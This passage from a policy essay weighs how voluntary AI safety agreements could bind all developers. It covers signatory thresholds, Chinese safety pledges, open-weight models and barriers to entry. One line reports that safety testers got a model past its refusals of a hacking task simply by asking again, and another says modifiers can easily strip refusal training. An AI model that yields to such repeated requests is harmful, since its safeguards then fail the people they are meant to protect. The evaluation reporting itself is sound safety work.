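A similar rule for AI might require at least five developers with at least 55% of worldwide revenue. In the example above, the five American firms, with 60%, would meet it alone, so the agreement could start without any Chinese firm. If the revenue threshold were two-thirds, they would need at least one Chinese firm. Lawmakers could also require signatories from more than one country, as Anthropic did in its June offer to slow down.

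Meeting the Paris Agreement's threshold brought the treaty into force for the countries that had joined but did not extend it to the rest. The threshold's purpose was to assure each party that enough others would act. Under an international AI agreement with the same clause, each government would still have to bind its own firms, so the effective voters would be governments rather than developers. If the agreement were pointless without both the United States and China, each would have a veto whatever percentages the clause required.

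The American government was not seeking such an agreement in autumn 2026. Shortly after a summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Safety pledges by Chinese companies

Chinese developers have also made promises, some of which closely resemble Western ones. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The signatories included DeepSeek and, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

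Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares this text with the commitments made in Seoul seven months earlier. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to define risk levels at which they would hold a model back. The Chinese text has more on data security and includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

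The Seoul summit's organisers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu AI signed there. Zhipu also signed the Chinese commitments, so the two original lists together contain 32 different firms. If those firms were the roll, the five Accord signatories among them would make up 16%. Both lists have since gained signatories, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese names on the Seoul list by February 2025.

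A revised text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, was released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and added passages on international cooperation and the risks of frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. That may not mean much, since the framework seems to have been partly a plan for carrying out the earlier promises. More seriously, the article reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled their commitments by then, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

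The newest pledge covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched it in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, which include security defences and user protection, but also making different companies' agents work together and speeding up the use of agents in manufacturing. Because a firm could sign for the commercial measures, its signature is hard to read as consent to a safety rule.

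The Chinese state is more closely involved in these pledges than the White House was in the Seoul commitments. A research institute under the industry ministry led the work on both the 2024 and the 2026 texts, and the ministry guides the alliance. Singer adds that earlier work by the alliance, including an industry pledge, became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He mentions no minimum share of signatories when he describes how those promises became law.

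The state's role again raises the problem of independence for a foreign official counting votes. If three Chinese developers all follow the ministry's lead, a head count records one opinion three times. American companies that depend on government contracts are not wholly independent either, but Anthropic was able to propose a law in November 2026 that the president's adviser attacked.

### How far open-weight models trail

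Foreign developers and open-weight releasers overlap, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they pose different problems for a count. An official first has to decide whether these models are good enough for their developers to matter.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects comparable estimates, including one for cybersecurity alone. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

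| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Average of the most capable models | 4 months |

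The two cybersecurity figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened. AISI found that the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. All these estimates compare released models, but closed developers have stronger ones in-house.

A model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

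The lag also limits what an agreement among closed developers can achieve, as in the earlier slowdown example. If the American closed developers paused together and Moonshot did not, Moonshot would match their publicly available models in about three months, or perhaps six or seven for hacking ability. Their unreleased models would give them some additional time. They would also have longer if open-weight developers rely on closed models' answers for training, because the pause would then slow those developers too.

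The result of a capability test for the roll would depend on when it was applied. If the test admitted every developer whose best model was within 90 days of the frontier, Moonshot would have qualified on 4 November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, and Moonshot would have dropped off the roll without having done anything. The result would also depend on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same model scored 55 on the day it first appeared, above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. A roll based on that score would have placed Moonshot among the leaders. Averaging several indexes over a year would make the roll steadier.

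### Downloads are not users

Deciding how much weight to give an open-weight releaser's vote is harder than deciding whether to include the developer. A hospital that runs Kimi on its own computers pays Moonshot nothing and does not appear in its user figures. Other companies can sell access to the model they host, and those sales appear in their accounts, not Moonshot's. Moonshot's own revenue also understates its reach compared with Anthropic's, because Moonshot charges half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text.

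Weighting votes by compute has the same defect. Three days after Moonshot unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines. If votes depended on the computing capacity a company owned, Moonshot would have the least influence when it relied most on other people's machines to run its model.

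Downloads might seem to be the obvious substitute, since sites that distribute models count them. The table shows three invented uses of one model.

| Who downloads the model | Downloads in a year | People served |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that offers it to customers | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| A firm whose test system fetches a fresh copy every night | 365 | 0 |
| A thousand hobbyists | 1,000 | 1,000 |

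The cloud company accounts for less than 0.1% of the downloads but more than 99.9% of the people served. A releaser could also gain votes by writing a short program to download its own model repeatedly. Published download shares, by country or by developer, therefore indicate interest in a model but are a poor basis for votes. They also leave out copies shared privately, and officials would have to decide whether a modified version under a new name still counts for the original developer.

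An official could ask the large hosts how much text each open-weight model processes for their customers, and credit that amount to the model's releaser. This would be much better evidence of use, and hosts already record it for billing. The count would still miss private copies. It would also give Moonshot votes for activity it cannot see, stop or earn money from. That conflicts with the reason for weighting votes, which was that size reflects a firm's power or its stake. Giving one vote to each releaser that passes a capability test would be cruder but easier to defend.

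### Who can consent for a released model

A closed developer trains the model, runs it and can change it, so one signature covers all three activities. For an open-weight model, three different parties may do these things: the releaser, a host that runs the model for customers, and a modifier that retrains it for a new purpose. The table shows who could carry out some common safety duties.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
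|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Releaser | Anyone, but too late to withhold the model |
| Let an auditor examine the training | Releaser | Releaser, if it kept the records |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Releaser | Modifiers can often remove this easily |
| Watch for misuse and ban users | Releaser | Each host, for its own customers; nobody, for private copies |
| Withdraw the model | Releaser | Hosts can stop offering it; nobody can recall the copies |

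AISI describes the loss of these options as permanent. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

The releaser's consent therefore matters most for duties that come before publication. These duties can often be enforced during a short interval before the weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, it could still have monitored users or withdrawn the model. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. An agreement could require releasers to keep and lengthen this interval, and to publish the weights only after an outside evaluator had finished testing.

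Duties that continue after a model is published require the cooperation of the companies that host it. AI Safety in China reports that China's industry alliance already treats cloud providers as the main point of control for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can install themselves, and is collecting the providers' best practices and running security tests. In the United States, a small number of cloud companies could likewise agree to watch for misuse of every model they host, whoever made it. A regulator would then need to count hosts separately from developers, since hosts' consent is not evidence that a developer could afford to delay a release, nor is a developer's consent evidence of what it costs to monitor customers.

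People who modify open-weight models are too numerous and too hard to find to list on a roll. Anyone with the weights and some rented chips can modify a model, and a person who strips out its safeguards in order to misuse it will not sign an agreement, so a legislature would have to deal with modifiers directly.

### Letting closed developers outvote releasers

Closed developers could use a vote to ban a competitor's way of doing business. Suppose a roll contains five closed developers and three releasers, and the five propose that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. The five could comply by switching off a service, but the releasers would have to stop publishing weights. The five votes would amount to 62.5% support, enough to bind all eight developers at a threshold of 60%.

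Releasers would have some reason to expect such a vote. Krywko reports that in July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that "full AI communism" could follow if open-weight models came to dominate, and called the prospect dystopian. OpenAI also stands to lose customers to cheap models that anyone can host.

Supporters of open weights add that the public would lose too. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argues that such models keep AI from remaining in the hands of technology giants. The argument suits China, whose companies lead in open-weight models, but AISI, which has no such interest, also lists several benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a special task and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging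 Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". On this view, an agreement that leaves out open-weight releasers leaves the risk in place, because an attacker refused hacking help by five closed developers can wait a few months for an open-weight model with the same ability and no working safeguards. Existing American arrangements have this gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk reportedly does not yet cover open-source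 models. Moonshot and Amazon, which made the two open-weight models that led Raschka's comparison, did not sign the Accord, although Stan reports that Amazon attended the event.

Both sides raise valid concerns, and a vote among all the developers resolves neither. Releasers who get a vote can still be outvoted if they are a minority. If the threshold is two-thirds, the three releasers in the example can block the withdrawal rule by voting together, but they can also block a duty to test models before publication, even though they could meet it.

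It would be better to separate the terms that open-weight releasers can meet from those they cannot. Releasers can test a model, admit an auditor and hold back a model that fails without giving up open release in general, so a common vote on these duties is no more unfair to them than to anyone else. A term that no releaser could meet for any model amounts to a ban, and competitors should not be able to impose one by counting their own votes. A legislature might still decide that models above some level of danger must stay closed, after hearing from the hospitals, researchers and small companies that use open weights and from people at risk of attack.

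Another possible safeguard is to require separate majorities among closed developers and open-weight releasers, much as New Mexico requires separate approval from the owners who pay an oil field's costs and those who do not. With so few firms, this could give one company a veto. If the releasers' group included only American developers within six months of the frontier, it might have contained Amazon alone in early December 2026. Amazon also supplies Anthropic and owns a large stake in it, so Amazon's vote would be an unreliable guide to what other releasers want.

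## Future entrants and agreements made before they arrive

An extended agreement would bind a future company as soon as it qualified. Officials can ask Moonshot or Amazon whether it accepts a rule, but they cannot ask a company that does not exist yet. Ordinary laws also bind people who arrived too late to vote on them, but legislators do not usually compete with those people for customers. The developers that draft an agreement would compete with newcomers, so they may benefit from terms that newcomers find expensive.

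### A fixed cost for firms of different sizes

Sacks's complaint about fixed costs also applies to extended agreements. Suppose a testing team and an auditor cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $5 billion and 25% for one that takes in $200 million. If each would otherwise make a 10% profit on its revenue, the large firm's profit falls from $500 million to $450 million, while the small firm goes from a $20 million profit to a $30 million loss.

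The large firm may even come out ahead, because the remaining firms can charge more if the rule keeps some competitors out of the market. The table shows what each firm would gain or lose from the rule if the firm sold as much as before at a higher price.

| Rise in prices | Firm earning $5,000 million | Firm earning $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| 1% | $0 | −$48 million |
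| 2% | +$50 million | −$46 million |

A large developer's signature on an agreement shows that it can bear the burden of complying, but could also mean that it expects this burden to keep others out.

### Wages and small coal mines

The economist Oliver Williamson described a similar mechanism in 1968, in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, using the American coal industry. Large mines had more machinery and used less labour per ton, so an industry-wide wage increase raised their costs less. Suppose a mechanised mine needs one hour of labour per ton and a small mine needs three. If every mine must pay $1 more an hour, the cost of a ton rises by $1 at the mechanised mine and $3 at the small one. If the price then rises by $2 because small mines cut production or close, the mechanised mine gains $1 a ton and the small one loses $1. The owner of the mechanised mine may therefore support a wage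 increase for the whole industry, even if they would oppose one that applied only to their own mine.

Williamson was writing about the dispute in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 U.S. Supreme Court case. The trustees of the miners' welfare fund had sued a small coal company for royalties due under the national wage agreement of 1950. The company replied that the union and the large operators had conspired to end overproduction by driving out small producers. It alleged that they had imposed the 1950 terms on every mine regardless of its ability to pay, and had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the government. It also alleged that they had urged the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, to cut back on purchases that were exempt from that wage. Other small producers in the Appalachian mountains made much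 the same complaint about uniform wages in *Ramsey v. United Mine Workers of America*.

The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the conspiracy had existed. It held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on other employers. It also held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even if they are meant to eliminate competition, and that the small company could not recover damages for what the Secretary of Labor had done.

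The ruling on lobbying matters more for extension. Developers that privately agreed to force costly terms on newcomers would risk an antitrust suit, but they could lawfully ask a government to impose the same terms. A newcomer would then have to rely on the extension procedure for protection.

Uniform terms can also favour small firms. In a companion case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Local Union No. 189 v. Jewel Tea Co.*, Justice Arthur Goldberg noted that a union's limit on the hours for selling fresh meat helped small shops at the expense of large ones. Supermarkets could sell packaged meat in the evening without a butcher, which small shops could not do. A limit on the largest training runs would likewise burden the leading AI developers but not a newcomer. An official has to examine each term, since the same agreement may contain some terms that favour large firms and others that favour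 small ones.

In Germany, the government did extend the terms, making a minimum wage for letter carriers binding on all postal companies from 1 January 2008, the day Deutsche Post, the former state monopoly, lost its last exclusive right to deliver letters. *Raising Rivals' Fixed (Labor) Costs* (Heitzler and Wey, 2010) analyses the bargain between such a firm and a union when the result will bind everyone, and finds that extension deters companies from entering the market and from investing in a delivery network. A threshold weighted by workers would have given the entrants little protection, because Deutsche Post employed so many of the country's letter carriers. In 2010 a federal court held the order unlawful because the ministry had not given the affected firms a proper hearing.

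In a wage agreement, employers at least bargain with a union, which may want a different wage from the one that best keeps competitors out, whereas AI developers would bargain only with one another.

### Who has reached the frontier since 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records promises seven firms made that July to have independent experts carry out some of their security testing, protect unreleased model weights, and develop a way of marking AI-generated content, such as a watermark. If a government had extended those terms, it would have relied on a list of firms that was out of date within eight months.

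Inflection, one of the seven, made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The company then turned to selling AI to businesses. It still signed the Seoul commitments that May, so an official who used the signatures to decide who gets a vote would have given a full vote to a company that had just lost most of the people who built its models.

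New companies also reached the frontier just as quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the Stanford University institute HAI, lists six companies in the top tier of a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the scores were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been among the seven firms at the White House. xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023, so neither could have had much influence on an agreement made that summer.

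On these scores, a cutoff of 25 points behind the leader would have put four firms on the list, and a cutoff of 80 points would have put six. DeepSeek was 79 points behind, which means that voters would prefer the leader's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time, so DeepSeek was not a negligible competitor.

### A fixed line and a moving one

A law can define a frontier developer by a fixed level of capability or by its distance from the leader. Suppose eight developers improve at the same pace and trail the leader by 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 20 months. If the law fixes the level at the leader's capability on the day it passes, the list of frontier developers at any later time includes every firm that has reached that level by then. If the law uses distance, with a limit of four months, the list includes every firm no more than four months behind the leader at the time.

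| Time since the law passed | Firms past the fixed line | Firms within four months of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| 6 months | 5 | 4 |
| 12 months | 6 | 4 |
| 24 months | 8 | 4 |

As costs fall, a fixed line will probably soon include many firms. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

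*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower fall in prices, roughly five- to tenfold a year. In a reader comment on the Epoch AI article, Nils Lehr suggested that prices also fall because investors cover the companies' losses, so part of the decline may not come from better technology.

These running costs show how quickly an ability once limited to a few firms becomes widely available. They do not show that a start-up can build a frontier model for a thirteenth of last year's price, because a developer also has to train the model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A rule for everyone who runs a model above a fixed threshold could therefore apply to people at home within a year.

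Roodman and Bye also calculate that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of crossing a legal threshold set at today's frontier would therefore fall fastest just after the law passed, when officials had the least experience of applying it.

If the cost of training falls too, the cost of compliance may become the larger obstacle to entry. Suppose a newcomer must spend $1,000 million on training to reach the threshold and $50 million on audits. If training costs fell fivefold a year and audit costs stayed the same, training would cost $40 million after two years, less than the audits.

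A fixed threshold works well for deciding which firms have duties, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it is two years behind the best model. A moving threshold keeps the list of voting firms short enough for negotiation. But if a law uses a fixed threshold for duties and a moving one for votes, the same four firms keep voting while the number of firms they bind grows from one to eight. Giving every bound firm a vote, as the previous section suggested for foreign developers, would correct this, but it would also let four trailing firms block the four leaders.

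### Letting the extension run out

Dutch law limits most extensions to two years. The parties then have to make or renew an agreement and show again that they represent enough of the sector. Under such a limit, a new AI developer would be bound by terms it had no part in for at most two years, and it would have a vote at the next count. But two years is a long time in this industry. At the rate Roodman and Bye found, a given score would become 169 times cheaper to reach in that time.

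A shorter term would be fairer to newcomers but would weaken the assurance that makes extension attractive. A developer that builds a testing laboratory expecting to recover the cost over four years wants to know that its rivals will have to test for four years too. Near the end of a term, a firm may also put off spending on a duty that might lapse. Each renewal also gives a reluctant firm another chance to hold out for concessions.

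If one extension ends before the next begins, a developer with a risky model could wait and release it during the gap. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the old terms in force until officials finish the new count. They would need to limit this to perhaps six months, or firms that liked the old terms would have a reason to delay the count.

### A vote on crossing the line

Under American farm law, new growers can vote in referendums on marketing orders without the consent of existing voters. Eligible voters are those who produced the crop during a recent period that the Secretary of Agriculture chooses, so a farmer who started after the last referendum can vote in the next one. The European AI Act uses a published computing threshold to assign duties rather than votes. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold.

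An AI statute could require any developer that crossed a published threshold to notify an official and join the roll. The incumbents could not keep a competitor out by declining to invite it, as they could at a White House ceremony.

Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens to an agreement already in force. Suppose four of five firms supported it and the threshold is two-thirds. If one newcomer joins the roll and objects, support drops to four in six, which is just enough. If another does the same, support drops to four in seven, or 57%, which is too low. If the extension ended at that point, every new arrival would threaten the rule, and opponents might rush a small developer onto the roll to defeat it. Not counting newcomers until the term ends would protect the rule but could leave them without a vote for most of two years.

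A compromise would be to hold an early count once newcomers make up a quarter of the firms on the roll. In this example, that would happen when the second newcomer arrives, since newcomers would then be two firms in seven, up from one in six. The existing terms would stay in force while officials carried out the count.

### Seats for small firms and the public

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, has long reserved three seats on its board for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. Its bylaws also require board members from the public to outnumber those from the industry.

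An AI law could add voting seats in the same way. With five developers and two public members, a two-thirds threshold would require five votes of seven. Three developers would be enough if both public members approved the terms, but all five would have to agree if both refused. The public members would have a strong say in whether a costly term was worth its effect on newcomers, and they could speak for the people the rule was meant to protect.

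Small developers are less dependable allies of firms that do not exist yet. A small developer that has just paid for its own testing team may want the next entrant to pay for one as much as OpenAI does. The weakness of public seats is that whoever appoints the members can replace them. If a new president could fill both seats, an election might change the number of developers that an agreement needs from three to five.

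### An official test of the effect on entry

The Securities Exchange Act bars the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from adopting a rule that burdens competition unless the burden is necessary or appropriate to the Act's purposes. FINRA's rules must meet the same standard. A similar duty would require an AI regulator to consider how a rule would affect newcomers, even if every existing developer was content with it.

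The regulator could not ask future newcomers, so it would need to assess the terms using a hypothetical one. For example, it might work out how much each term would cost a firm with $200 million in revenue, and how long it would delay that firm's first model. In the earlier example, this would immediately reveal the 25% burden. The regulator could then look for a cheaper way to get the same protection, or ask the signatories to explain why there was none.

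Requiring regulators to estimate how a rule would affect future entry would lead to delay and litigation. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the agency had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects. An opponent of an AI safety rule could challenge an estimate of future entry even more easily, since nobody can observe the companies that a rule discouraged. Lawmakers could let a rule stand while a court reviewed the estimate, but a newcomer might run out of money before the court finished.

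### Lighter duties for small firms

A more direct remedy is to make duties rise with a developer's size, as the FRONTIER Act would. Federal law applied a simple version of this to coal mining from 1952, exempting underground mines with fewer than 15 workers from its main safety enforcement provisions. Congress ended the exemption in 1966 and passed a much stricter law three years later.

Neumann and Nelson (1982), in *Safety Regulation and Firm Size*, found that safety regulations had forced some small mines to close, as critics of uniform rules would expect, and that the 1969 law had contributed to a fall in productivity. They weighed these losses against safer working conditions, but warned that counting only deaths might overstate the benefit, because non-fatal accidents had increased after 1970. The motive for the laws is harder to establish. Henderson (1977) considered whether political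 support for them came from militant miners or from producers that wanted a barrier to entry, and gave evidence for and against the second explanation.

Someone concerned mainly with safety can reply that a roof collapse is just as deadly in a mine with 14 workers. The reply is stronger for AI, because a small developer's accident can harm people who have never heard of the company. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each developer has a 10% chance a year of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. If five incumbents adopt the safeguards and two newcomers are exempt, the chance of at least one disaster is 23% a year, more than three times the 7% chance if all seven adopt them.

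An exemption would also reward firms for keeping their revenue low. A developer could give its model away, stay below the revenue limit and avoid the duties while millions of people used the model. If a firm grew quickly, its rivals could not tell in advance which rules it would be following. Anthropic's revenue rose so fast in 2026 that a firm on a similar path could pass through several tiers in a year.

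This reply does not justify charging every firm the same amount. The United States requires every company to show that a new drug is safe and effective, but it waives the application fee, now more than $4 million, for the first drug of a company with fewer than 500 employees. An AI law could similarly set the tests according to the model's abilities and determine who pays for them according to the developer's size. If the two firms in the opening example shared their combined bill of $100 million in proportion to revenue, the large one would pay about $96 million and the small one about $4 million, or 1.9% of revenue each.

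The large firm might well withdraw its support for the agreement if it had to pay for a competitor's audits. The government could pay instead, though the audits would then depend on its budget. Neither arrangement would shorten the audit, and a three-month delay is much harder on a start-up with ten months of cash than on Google.
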